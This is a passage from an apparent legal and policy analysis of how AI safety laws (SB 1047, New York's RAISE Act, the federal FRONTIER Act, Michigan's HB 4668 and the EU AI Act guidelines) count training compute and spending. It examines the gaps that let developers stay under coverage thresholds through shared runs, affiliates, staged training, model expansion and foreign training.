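The methods split differently on purchased datasets. If a developer pays $15 million for answers written by human experts, Casper and colleagues include the payment in the cost. The Forum's and the Commission's methods both leave it out because it adds nothing to an operation count. If another company's model wrote the answers and the dataset is private, the Commission's rule seems to require the buyer to count the computing the seller used, even though the buyer may not know how much that was.

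Erben and colleagues recommend not counting the generation of synthetic data that doesn't depend on the current state of the model being trained. They treat this data like human-written data because developers can reuse it to train any number of models, but they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They would count the generation of data that does depend on the model's current state, such as the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself.

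Safety work is the hardest of the three. Suppose a developer's training cost is $97 million, and it is considering $5 million of further training to make the model refuse dangerous requests. If that training counts, the developer would cross the $100 million threshold and become subject to the law's duties. Casper and colleagues' exemption removes this incentive to skip the safety training.

Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption. It's often difficult to separate techniques that make a model safer from those that make it more capable, and safety training can do both. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it much more useful. A developer could reasonably describe the same $5 million as spending on safety or on capability.

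The Commission's line avoids some of this because it depends on what the computing did, not why the developer did it. Training a model to refuse counts because it changes the model's weights, while testing it for dangerous behaviour doesn't count because the weights stay the same. The Forum would also count the refusal training, but not the computing for a separate model that filters the main one's answers. A regulator could check the Commission's line fairly easily from a developer's logs, but to check a purpose it would have to decide what the developer intended. However, under the Commission's line, the developer at $97 million still has a reason to skip the extra training.

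### The objection to broad counting

A broad count closes loopholes, but it is also vaguer and more expensive to carry out. The necessary records may not exist. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a project that kept unusually careful accounts and reported using 2,020 chip-hours. Even so, that total left out some early jobs that had no central log, which would have added an estimated 6 percent, and nobody recorded the chip time for the warm-up. The project's chip bill was $4,000, and a laboratory with hundreds of researchers running jobs on several clusters would have much more to reconstruct.

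Attributing shared costs to particular models is harder still. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on an experiment that improves its next three models. It could assign about $13 million to each, all $40 million to the first, or the full $40 million to each. If the threshold applies to each model separately, this choice could determine which models the law covers. Erben and colleagues find the same difficulty with helper models, which score or write training examples for the main model. They say there is no reliable way to work out how much of the main model's quality came from the computing used for the helper.

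They also warn that detailed tracking makes a developer's monitoring systems more complicated and costly. They propose letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20 percent of the compute, unless the regulator asks about them. That is reasonable for the thresholds they had in mind, which are a factor of ten apart. It would work poorly for a $100 million threshold, because the untracked activities could be worth up to $20 million.

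The Commission's tolerance has the same weakness. The Commission accepts a developer's best estimate if the error is within 30 percent of the reported figure. Under a similar rule for costs, a developer could report $80 million in good faith when the true cost was $104 million.

These objections are strongest against counting every experiment. They are weaker against counting later training and privately generated data, because those jobs are usually large and the developer knows which model they were for. A cost threshold could include both and exclude small experiments without losing much, although whether to count large failed runs would remain in dispute.

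### The FRONTIER Act's spending test

The federal FRONTIER Act avoids most of these disputes by using the developer's whole development budget. The bill applies 36-month spending and revenue tests to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations. Such a company is a "large" developer if it and its affiliates meet the thresholds of $1 billion in AI development spending and $50 million in revenue, and "very large" if they meet the thresholds of $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

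Large developers must publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Very large developers must also hire a licensed organization to assess whether their precautions are good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' text defines the spending as amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". The total includes failed runs, discarded branches, purchased datasets and safety tests. A developer cannot lower that total by calling part of its final run an experiment or by spreading its spending over thirty small models.

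A company also can't lower its total by spreading a purchase over several years in its accounts, because the bill counts amounts paid or incurred regardless of how the company books them. If a company buys $900 million of chips and expects to use them for five years, its accountants would normally record $180 million a year, or $540 million over any three years, but the bill would still count the full $900 million. Delaying a large expense past the end of the year also achieves little, because the 36-month window moves forward on the first day of every month.

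The new disputes are about the word "attributable". AI companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and serving customers isn't on the bill's list. Suppose a company buys $1.5 billion of chips and uses 60 percent of their time for development. The company is below the threshold if only that share, $900 million, counts, but well above it if the whole purchase does. The definition has no rule for splitting shared costs, so it's also unclear whether the 60 percent should be based on the company's plans when it bought the chips or on how it later used them. The same problem arises with engineers who divide their time between research and products, and with security staff who protect the whole company.

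Some companies might dispute the scope of "artificial intelligence development", which isn't limited to frontier models. Under the bill, a carmaker that had trained one model above 10^26 operations could also have to count its self-driving program.

Because the bill counts what the company actually paid or owed, it also lets discounts and free credits reduce the counted cost, which market-price formulas had prevented. If a cloud company gives a developer $300 million of free computing, it isn't clear that the developer has "paid or incurred" anything. The cloud company's own costs of providing the computing could count if it is an affiliate of the developer, but a minority investor usually wouldn't be an affiliate.

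Counting operations raises the same question about which activities to include. The bill counts the original run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 3 × 10^25 to generate data could argue that it has trained no frontier model, and if it's right, its spending is irrelevant.

The revenue condition creates another gap. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it has much to sell. Because a company must meet both conditions, the venture would stay out of the "very large" category however much it spent. With revenue of $50 million or less, it wouldn't count as "large" either, and would have only the basic duties that apply to every frontier developer, such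 as publishing a report on each new model. King proposes that either condition be enough for the top category. Extending that to the "large" category would bring in the research venture, but also any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue, however little it spent on AI.

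## Dividing training among companies and countries

When two or more companies share the work of training, the law has to specify whose spending to add together, because that can determine whether any of them is covered.

Under the 2025 RAISE Act, companies that split the cost of training a frontier model may avoid the Act's duties. Suppose a parent company and its subsidiary each spend $60 million on compute for the same model, which takes more than 10^26 operations. It is a frontier model because its total compute cost is $120 million, regardless of who paid. But the duties apply only to a "large developer", and under the New York State Senate's text, that status depends on what one "person" has spent. If the parent and the subsidiary are separate persons, each has spent only $60 million, so neither is a large developer. If they are one person, the duties apply.

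### Acting in concert

The drafters in New York and California dealt with this in the definition of "person", which in both texts includes individuals, companies, joint ventures and a "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that train a model together could therefore count as one person with a single total of $120 million, even without a common owner or a written contract.

Neither text defines "acting in concert". The wording closely matches California's campaign-finance law, which voters adopted in 1974 and which is now *Government Code Section 82047* (2025). In *Fair Political Practices Com. v. Suitt* (1979), a court called this wording broad. But the court was deciding whether it covered a legislative caucus, so the case gives little guidance on two companies sharing a training run.

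California's campaign-finance regulator has a more specific rule for adding up spending. Under the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Independent Expenditures; When Aggregated* (1995), the spending of several entities counts together if the same individual, or a majority of the same people, directs and controls it. Entities with the same majority owner also count together, unless they make their spending decisions independently. An AI regulator could adopt much the same rule for training costs, but the 2025 RAISE Act gave no agency the power to write one. The amended act gives a state office rulemaking power but no longer has a cost test.

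Some laws use the phrase "in concert" more narrowly. California's *Financial Code section 31048* (1995) applies it only to people who acquire or hold control of a company. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act don't limit it this way, so someone could argue that a developer and its cloud supplier act in concert because they cooperate closely on a training run. A court probably wouldn't read the phrase that broadly, but neither text defines its limits.

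The definition also leaves open which member of the group must publish the safety plan or pay a penalty. This hardly matters for a parent and its subsidiary, but two rivals that shared a training run would probably disagree about who is responsible.

### Adding up affiliates

Lawmakers can also look at ownership instead of conduct. The New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A regulator has to prove only that this control exists, not that the affiliates worked together.

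The amended act combines affiliates only for its $500 million revenue test. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. If two sister companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to one model, neither exceeds that threshold alone. The state would have to show that they acted in concert, a phrase the amendment kept.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to adding up training costs, because it combines affiliates' AI development spending as well as their revenue. But the definition of affiliate in the U.S. House of Representatives' text has an odd gap. It covers an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Suppose a parent has spent $900 million on AI development and directly owns a laboratory that has spent $200 million. Together they exceed the bill's $1 billion threshold,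 but on a literal reading they aren't affiliates, because there is no intermediary between them. They would be affiliates if the parent owned the laboratory through a holding company.

The bill's apparent exception for direct parents looks like a drafting slip. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the thresholds as "measured with affiliates" and doesn't mention such an exception. A court might well read the bill as including direct parents anyway. New York's definition avoids the problem by using the words "directly or indirectly".

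The federal bill also applies its 10^26-operation test to a single "entity", without including affiliates. It doesn't define "entity" or mention groups acting in concert. If two companies each did half the training of a model that took more than 10^26 operations, they could dispute whether either "has trained" it, although the natural answer is that both have.

Affiliate rules can also combine the spending of companies that operate independently. An investment fund might control two AI companies that compete with each other, share no staff and each spend $60 million a year on training. A rule based on common control would count $120 million for each. The campaign-finance exception for independent decisions would count their spending separately, but the regulator would then have to investigate how independent they were.

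As introduced, Michigan's HB 4668, the *artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act* (2025), has no affiliate rule, no definition of "person", and no general clause against restructuring a company to avoid the law.

Even so, the Michigan bill handles the parent and subsidiary with one $120 million model fairly well. It counts the full cost of the models that a person "has developed", not just the share that person paid, so each company could be covered if each developed the model. The bill leaves a gap when the companies develop separate models. If two subsidiaries of the same parent each develop a $60 million model within the same 12 months, neither reaches the $100 million threshold, though a single company that developed both would be covered.

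### Formal partners

An affiliate rule covers companies linked by control, so it misses unrelated companies that share a training run. Casper and colleagues would treat such companies as one developer if they are "in formal partnership", to stop them from dividing up one model. They acknowledge that detailed standards would still have to address crowdsourced training, where many participants contribute computing.

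A partnership agreement is easier to recognize than "acting in concert", but companies can cooperate without signing one. For example, one company could openly release a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, for another to finish. Casper and colleagues note that their definition would stop this only if the companies had agreed to it by contract.

### Why the corporate-formalities clause does less than it seems

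Courts already have ways to look past a company's formal structure. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, which favours laws triggered by a company's total spending, considers the objection that developers could split research costs among new companies. In response, it lists several existing doctrines, including veil piercing, in which a court holds a company's owners responsible for its debts, and labor law's integrated-enterprise test, which can treat closely linked companies as one employer. It adds that any bad-faith evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

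That last point is more convincing for the paper's illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year than for $100 million, which more companies could reach. The doctrines also serve different purposes. Treating several companies as one employer can help determine whether a law applies to them, whereas veil piercing determines who pays once somebody is liable.

In AGORA's copy, SB 1047 requires courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies set up their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure would hinder obtaining penalties, damages or an injunction.

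Suppose a developer put a covered model that cost $140 million to train into a subsidiary with almost no assets. If the subsidiary broke the law and someone died as a result, the penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the training cost, or $14 million. The subsidiary couldn't pay, but under this clause the court could collect from the parent.

The clause would do much less about a divided training budget. It concerns liability for violations, and the bill's main duties applied only to the developer of a covered model. If the two companies that spent $60 million each were separate persons and neither counted as the developer, they would have none of those duties to violate and the state would have nothing to recover. A lawyer could argue that avoiding coverage is itself a way of avoiding liability, but that might satisfy only the first condition and not the second.

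The New York State Senate's earlier print of the RAISE Act had nearly the same clause. The version that passed in 2025 dropped it.

### When the model changes hands

A company could also buy a finished model without having spent anything on training. Under the 2025 RAISE Act, if the seller transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the buyer became the large developer and took on the duties from then on. If the Act had lacked this rule, the buyer of a $140 million model could have offered it to the public without being a large developer.

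The buyer became the large developer only if the seller transferred full rights to the model. A seller that kept a licence to use the model in its own products hadn't done that, even if the buyer held the weights and made all the sales. The act would still have applied to the model in part, because handing it to the buyer could count as deploying it, and the seller had to have a safety plan in place before doing that. But later duties, such as reporting safety incidents, would have fallen on the seller, which no longer ran the model.

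A seller could also transfer everything to a company with very little money. The duties would move with the model, but the buyer couldn't pay the penalty, which could reach $10 million for a first violation. The dropped corporate-formalities clause might have helped here, at least if the buyer and seller were affiliated. Ordinary veil piercing would still have been available, since the act didn't limit other laws.

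The amended act doesn't transfer a developer's duties to a company that buys the model. It defines a frontier developer as whoever trained the model or started training it, so a company that only buys one doesn't qualify. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement naming the company and its main owners, and must renew it whenever ownership of the model changes, so the state would learn of a sale. SB 1047 and HB 4668 don't transfer a developer's duties to buyers either.

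### Four arrangements

The table shows the result of each approach for four ways of dividing the work. The affiliate column is for a hypothetical law that adds up affiliates' training costs, which none of these texts quite does.

| Arrangement | Acting in concert | Affiliates added up | Formal partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and subsidiary spend $60 million each on one model | One developer | One developer | Unclear if they have no agreement |
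| Two unrelated companies spend $60 million each under a joint-venture agreement | One developer | Two developers | One developer |
| A contractor trains a $120 million model and hands over the weights | Probably one developer | Two developers | Client counts the cost of outsourced work |
| One company spends $60 million continuing from another's openly released $60 million model, with no agreement | Two developers | Two developers | Two developers |

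In the second row, each company does its own share of the training. If they instead set up a jointly owned company to do it all, that company spends the full $120 million, and no spending has to be combined across companies. Ownership still matters for revenue tests. A new joint venture may have no revenue, so under the amended RAISE Act it is "large" only if at least one owner counts as an affiliate. If each owns half, it isn't obvious that either controls it, and the act doesn't define control. A shareholder agreement that gave one owner the deciding vote would probably give that owner control.

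Hiring a contractor to train the model is a harder case. SB 1047 defined the developer as the person that "performs the initial training", which is the contractor, so the client could end up with a $120 million model and none of a developer's duties. The state's best reply, which seems fairly strong, would be that the two acted in concert, since the client ordered and paid for the model.

New York's 2025 buyer rule would have covered the client once the contractor handed over all its rights. But a contract can give the client those rights from the start, leaving the contractor nothing to transfer. The state would then again have needed to show that the two acted in concert. Casper and colleagues avoid this problem by counting what a developer buys and outsources as well as the work it does itself.

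None of the approaches combines the two companies in the last row, which is reasonable if they really acted separately. Casper and colleagues leave out the cost of open resources that a developer gets for free from others, partly because that cost is often impossible to trace and anyone can use the resources. They suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the previous six months, so that a developer can't exclude its pretraining by publishing the half-finished model. Without an agreement between them, the two companies aren't one developer, so the exception doesn't apply.

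The case is less clear if the companies have an understanding but no contract. Suppose they share several investors, the first announces its release date months ahead, and the second reserves thousands of chips starting the week after the release. A regulator could try to prove coordination from messages and timing under the "acting in concert" wording, but would have very little evidence if the law required a formal partnership. Separately, a law could count the first company's $60 million toward the cost of the second company's model without treating the two as one developer.

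### Training abroad

Moving the chips to another country does not necessarily take a model outside New York's RAISE Act. Both the 2025 act and its amended version apply to a model if any part of its development, deployment or operation takes place in New York. A company that trains a model in Norway and sells access to it in New York is still covered. A company whose engineers direct the Norwegian training from Manhattan is arguably covered too, even if it never sells the model in the state.

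SB 1047 had no territorial clause, and neither does HB 4668. Gluck writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that SB 53 isn't limited to models with a connection to California either. These texts may not be broader than New York's, though, because US courts generally presume that a state's law doesn't govern conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature has made clear that it should.

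Training on cheaper chips abroad doesn't lower the cost counted under New York's 2025 formula or Michigan's, because both use US cloud prices wherever the training takes place. At a US price of $2 an hour, a run of 70 million chip-hours counts as $140 million, even if the developer paid $1.30 an hour overseas.

Using a foreign subsidiary doesn't take the spending out of the total either, because New York's definitions of "person" and "affiliate" aren't limited to American companies. A subsidiary in Ireland can act in concert with its parent in California, and under the amended act the subsidiary's revenue counts too.

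The FRONTIER Act is less clear about foreign spending. It counts amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce", and in US law foreign commerce normally means commerce between the United States and other countries. Suppose a group spends $700 million on AI development in the United States, and its Irish subsidiary pays an Irish cloud company another $400 million. If the American parent funds the subsidiary or uses the resulting model, there is a good case for counting all $1.1 billion. If the Irish business funds itself and serves only Irish customers, the group could argue that only the $700 million counts, which would put it below the $1 billion threshold. Because this bill uses actual payments rather than US market prices, cheap foreign chips also reduce the total.

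### Evidence abroad

A law can apply to a model even if nobody in the state can check what the model cost. The logs and invoices that show the chip-hours may be in another country, along with the people who understand them.

An American developer that rents chips in Malaysia should have its own invoices and logs. A US court can usually order a company to produce records it controls, even if they are stored abroad. But the state may not get the cloud company's copy, which would show whether the developer's version is complete. If the cloud company does no business in the United States, it might ignore a demand from a state attorney general, and local law might forbid it to comply. Dividing the training among several foreign suppliers would make a missing invoice harder to notice.

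SB 1047 would have required operators of very large computing clusters to keep this kind of record. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, record the source of payment and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. The wording didn't exclude foreign operators. But California would have had trouble enforcing it against a company with nothing in the United States, and the penalty for a first violation would have been at most $50,000.

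Records held by a foreign subsidiary are a little easier to reach. The parent may claim that the subsidiary runs its own affairs and keeps its own files. That claim is awkward under a law that counts affiliates together, because the subsidiary is an affiliate only if the parent controls it, and a parent with control can normally get the files. But the parent may not be able to make engineers in another country testify.

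A foreign developer that sells to New Yorkers but has no American office is harder to investigate. If it concludes that its model cost $95 million, the state has little to inspect. The state's main leverage is access to its market. Under the 2025 text, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, which would have given a developer that wanted to keep its New York customers a reason to cooperate.

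That leverage is missing when a developer uses its model only internally and only abroad. Suppose a company trains a trading model in Singapore, runs it there and never offers it to anyone else. The 2025 RAISE Act treated internal use as deployment, but it would have covered the model only if that use took place in New York. The amended act limits "deploy" to making a model available to third parties, although a model used internally in New York may still be "operating" there. Neither version would cover the Singapore model unless it was partly developed or operated in New York, even if the company's head office were in Manhattan. The FRONTIER Act might cover the model if it traded on American markets, since the bill includes models "used" in foreign commerce.

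A federal law could be drafted to cover such a model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model at 10^26 operations or more and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It counts internal use as deployment, and its safety standards and government examinations apply wherever the model is used, so federal examiners could ask an American company about a model it runs in Singapore. If the developer is itself a Singapore company with no American customers, the examiners would have no obvious way to make it answer.

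## Dividing training into stages

A company working alone can still divide a model's training over time. Suppose it trains a base model for $95 million and later spends another $90 million training the same model further. The finished model used $185 million of computing, but a $100 million threshold covers it only if the law requires adding the two amounts.

The same question arises for operations. Assuming $2 per chip-hour and 16-bit arithmetic, training the base model takes about 6.8 × 10^25 operations and the further training takes about 6.4 × 10^25. Neither stage reaches 10^26 alone, but together they total 1.3 × 10^26.

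### How developers train a model further

Besides fine-tuning a model or using reinforcement learning, a developer can continue its pretraining with more or newer data. The developer can also use model expansion, which means copying the trained model's weights into part of a larger network, adding new weights around them, and training the result.

These stages have no sharp technical boundaries. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that pretraining and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect. Training may also have many more than two stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

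### SB 1047 and the $95 million base model

SB 1047's main definition covers a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It doesn't specify whether "trained" includes every stage of training. In AGORA's copy of the bill, a separate rule covers a model created by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

The $95 million base model isn't covered, so the fine-tuning rule can't apply to its further training, even though that training uses twice the operations and nine times the money that the rule requires. The company is covered only if the main definition adds the stages together.

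The company could argue that it doesn't. The drafters limited their rule for fine-tuning to models that were already covered, so they presumably didn't want other fine-tuning to count. The main definition also uses the price of computing "at the start of training", which suggests one job with one starting date. Pistillo and Villalobos also say the bill "appears" to leave out later training of an uncovered model.

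But the bill defines "fine-tuning" as adjusting the weights of a *covered* model or its derivative. By that definition, the $90 million of further training isn't fine-tuning, so the obvious word for it is "training". The state could then argue that the company spent $185 million training a model with 1.3 × 10^26 operations. This argument seems slightly stronger, especially if the company just continued pretraining.

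SB 1047 required a developer to have a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before beginning "to initially train" a covered model. A company that decided on further training only after finishing the base model would already have missed that deadline. A court might treat the start of the further training as the relevant date instead. A company that had planned to spend $185 million from the outset would have a much weaker excuse for not complying before it trained the base model.

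Adding the stages together also leaves open which price applies to later stages. Suppose a smaller developer uses 30 million chip-hours when the market price is $2 per chip-hour, then another 18 million after the price has risen to $2.74. The total is $96 million if the starting price applies throughout, and about $109 million if each stage has its own price. The fine-tuning rule used the price at the start of fine-tuning, but the main definition had no such provision for later stages.

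The fine-tuning rule's $10 million condition would hardly ever have mattered. At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic cost about $42 million. The price would have to fall below 48 cents per chip-hour to bring that cost under $10 million.

### Cheap fine-tunes of a covered model

SB 1047 also applied some duties to a "covered model derivative", which included a copy of a covered model fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, these definitions exclude a $1 million fine-tune of a covered model, because it used too little computing to be a covered model and cost too little to be a derivative.

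That would be a strange result, since the bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In theory, a developer could have kept its covered model private, released only a version fine-tuned for $9 million, and argued that the prohibition didn't apply to that version.

A court would probably have resisted this. The derivative category also included a covered model "combined with other software", which might describe most fine-tuned models once they were part of a product. The original developer had to explain in its safety protocol how it tested for risks from later modifications, including fine-tuning of any cost. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the $10 million condition in one place, but elsewhere they describe any fine-tune below 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative, which may be closer to what the drafters meant.

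### New York's final run

The New York State Senate's 2025 text would weaken the state's position in the $185 million case, because its cost test covers only the "final training run". Its operations test has no such limit, so a court could add up the operations from both stages and still count only part of the cost.

If the last stage is the final run, the cost is $90 million. If "final" distinguishes the main run from earlier trials, the cost might be $95 million. Both figures are below the threshold. To reach $185 million, the state would have to show that the two stages were one run with a break in the middle.

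A pause alone can't be enough to end a training run, because large jobs often stop when hardware fails and resume from a saved checkpoint. A planned two-week pause with no change of data would look like one run, but a six-month gap followed by reinforcement learning would be much harder to count as one.

### Laws that add the stages together

California's *SB 53* (2025) settles this question for thresholds measured in operations. Its total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same clause. Under either law, the company's finished model has a total of 1.3 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model.

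Both laws also cover a developer that has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. The company would therefore be covered from the start of the base run if it had already planned the further training. If it decided on that training later, it would presumably become covered when the training began.

A law with a dollar threshold could use the same clause, along with a rule on which price applies to each stage. It would also need a rule for models that share a base. Suppose a developer trains one base model for $80 million and makes three specialized versions for $15 million each. Each version costs $95 million including the base, so none exceeds a $100 million per-model threshold. The developer has spent $125 million in total, but adding up the three versions' costs wrongly gives $285 million because it counts the base three times. Michigan's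 HB 4668 refers to a "total quantity of computing power" across models, which most naturally means counting each chip-hour once.

The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same clause for operations, but it refers to any other "substantial modification". The U.S. House text defines that as a significant change in how a model is *deployed*, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Model expansion changes the model itself, so it doesn't fit that definition well. It might count as fine-tuning instead. The official in charge could also clarify the point, since the bill requires criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days.

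### The European rule for modified models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a large pretraining run and any later development by the same provider, before or after release, as work on a single model. The provider must estimate the total compute before the large run begins and keep tracking it throughout the model's life. It must notify the Commission within two weeks if the total passes 10^25 operations or it learns that the total will.

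Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

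This can leave a gap near the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the addition is only 31 percent of the original, so the second company isn't a provider, and the first company's model is below the threshold. Based on compute alone, neither company has to carry out the systemic-risk duties.

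The Commission describes the one-third figure as indicative. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still decide that the second company is a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

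### The proposal to count fine-tuning above 15 percent

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower fraction for the United States and would apply it to the original developer as well. They would add fine-tuning compute to the original training compute only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original, whether in one round or several. They wrote this rule for a 2023 executive order that set a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but a law could use the same rule for costs.

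They want to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call "disguised model retraining". Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as pretraining. They found more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one public website, and it would be impractical for regulators to track all fine-tuning.

The 15 percent figure comes from DeepMind's 2022 *Chinchilla* study of how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. The calculation is short:

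1. The error varies by about 1 percent between otherwise similar models, so an improvement has to be about 2 percent to be statistically clear.
2. The error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15.
3. Reducing the error to 98 percent of its earlier value therefore requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144.

That is 14.4 percent more compute, which they round up to 15.

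The calculation shows when an improvement becomes detectable, not when a model becomes dangerous. It also assumes that the additional training works like more pretraining. Fine-tuning on well-chosen data can produce much larger improvements with less compute, and the paper cites a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of pretraining compute.

Under a dollar threshold, the rule would also miss some models that cost more than the threshold. A developer with a $95 million base model could add $14 million of fine-tuning, just under 15 percent, and still report $95 million for a model that cost $109 million. With $15 million of fine-tuning, the counted cost would jump to $110 million. Any base model costing between about $87 million and $100 million could pass the threshold uncounted in this way. The gap is limited, because the true total for such a model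 could never exceed $115 million.

### How much computing now comes after pretraining

Pistillo and Villalobos chart three fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, all from 2021 or 2022. Fine-tuning each one took less than 10 percent as much compute as its original training. Reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger part of training.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours across the full development of a group of language models, or 17 percent of all the computing, not counting data generated in advance. By Pistillo and Villalobos's measure, reinforcement learning took at least 20 percent as much computing as pretraining, which is above their 15 percent threshold. According to the paper, the share is likely to grow because reasoning models write longer outputs and developers increasingly train models to use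 tools over many steps.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how a developer should divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a tiny model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as the budget grew. But for larger models, more reinforcement learning did little to raise the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 tries, and sometimes slightly lowered it, so the 32 percent figure is weak evidence about frontier models.

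Actual shares vary a lot. For DeepSeek's R1, training after the base model was only about 5 percent of the total.

If a law counts only the base run, it leaves out more of a model's cost when later stages make up a larger share of the total. Under a $100 million threshold, a model with 5 percent of its cost in later stages can cost up to about $105 million in total without being covered. At 17 percent the limit is about $120 million, and at 32 percent it is about $147 million.

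### Enlarging a trained model

Model expansion can lower the training cost counted toward a legal threshold. A developer might train a small network for $60 million, enlarge it, and spend another $70 million training the larger one. If the law treats them as separate models, neither exceeds a $100 million threshold. A rule that adds the cost of both stages would count $130 million, which puts the larger model over the threshold.

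Expansion also saves computing, because the larger network starts with weights that already work and so learns faster than one trained from scratch. If a model would normally cost $150 million to train and expansion saves 40 percent, the whole job costs $90 million. Adding the costs of the stages together doesn't raise this figure, because $90 million is the correct total.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate savings of 20 to 76 percent, depending on the method. They draw on studies from 2022 to 2024 that mostly used small models. One method saved about 45 percent on BERT-Base, a language model from 2018, and about 23 percent on a medium-sized version of GPT-2. Another saved 76 percent on an image-recognition model, about 39 percent on BERT-Base, and 60 percent on a small GPT model. It isn't clear how much of these savings would carry over to a model costing $100 million.

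One proposal would halve the US threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 operations, or lower it to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. These are equivalent to about $50 million and $20 million. The lower thresholds would be harsh on some developers. If expansion saved a developer only 20 percent, its $50 million model would be comparable to one that cost $62.5 million from scratch, which is far below the normal threshold. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by denying that it used expansion, so the regulator would need to know how the model began.

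SB 1047 would have dealt with expansion only partly. Pistillo and Villalobos classify expansion as a modification unrelated to fine-tuning, which would make an expanded copy of a covered model a derivative. That classification fits if the developer trains only the new weights, but retraining the old weights on additional data as well seems to meet the bill's definition of fine-tuning.

### Time windows

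A threshold on total spending also needs a period over which to count the spending. Michigan's rule uses 12 months. A developer that spends $180 million on one model, evenly over 24 months, would have a 12-month total of $90 million if costs count when the resources are used, or $180 million if they all count when the model is completed.

Completion is the more natural date, since the bill refers to when "the computing power was used" only to set the price. But on that reading, the developer isn't covered during the two years of training. A model that the developer keeps updating after release also has no obvious completion date.

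The table applies a $100 million threshold to three spending patterns and shows the highest total each would reach. In the last row, the base run and the further training take six months each, with a year between them.

| Spending pattern | 12 months, by date of use | 12 months, by completion | 36 months, by date of use | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $180 million model, trained evenly over 24 months | $90 million | $180 million | $180 million | $180 million |
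| One $30 million model a year for six years | $30 million | $30 million | $90 million | $180 million |
| $95 million base model, then $90 million of further training | $95 million | $185 million if one model, $95 million if two | $185 million | $185 million |

A 36-month window covers both large models without covering the company that spends $30 million a year. The FRONTIER Act uses this period, though with much higher thresholds. A lifetime total is the hardest to avoid, but it eventually covers that company too.

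The lifetime total in New York's 2025 text would have avoided this last result in most cases, because it counted only spending on frontier models and so excluded spending on ordinary $30 million models.

The window also determines how long the duties last. Under Michigan's bill, a developer that finishes a $180 million model and trains nothing else is no longer a "large developer" a year later, even if millions of people still use the model. Under New York's lifetime total, it would have stayed covered. Under the federal bill, it could lose its "large" status once enough of its spending fell outside the 36-month window, but it would keep the basic duties that apply to any company that has trained a frontier model.

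Deliberately slowing down a run to stay under a cost threshold would greatly delay the model. To keep a $180 million run below $100 million in every 12-month period, a developer would have to spread it over nearly 22 months. With a 36-month window, it would need about five and a half years, and by then competitors would probably have much better models. Returning to an older base model after a year is more plausible, because a developer might do that for ordinary commercial reasons.

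## Distillation and other ways to buy capability outside the counted run

A developer can also get a capable model cheaply by training it on the answers of a larger model that somebody has already paid to train. If the larger model cost $140 million to train and the smaller one $7 million, a $100 million per-model threshold covers only the larger one. New York's 2025 text had a rule to address this, but the 2026 amendment removed it.

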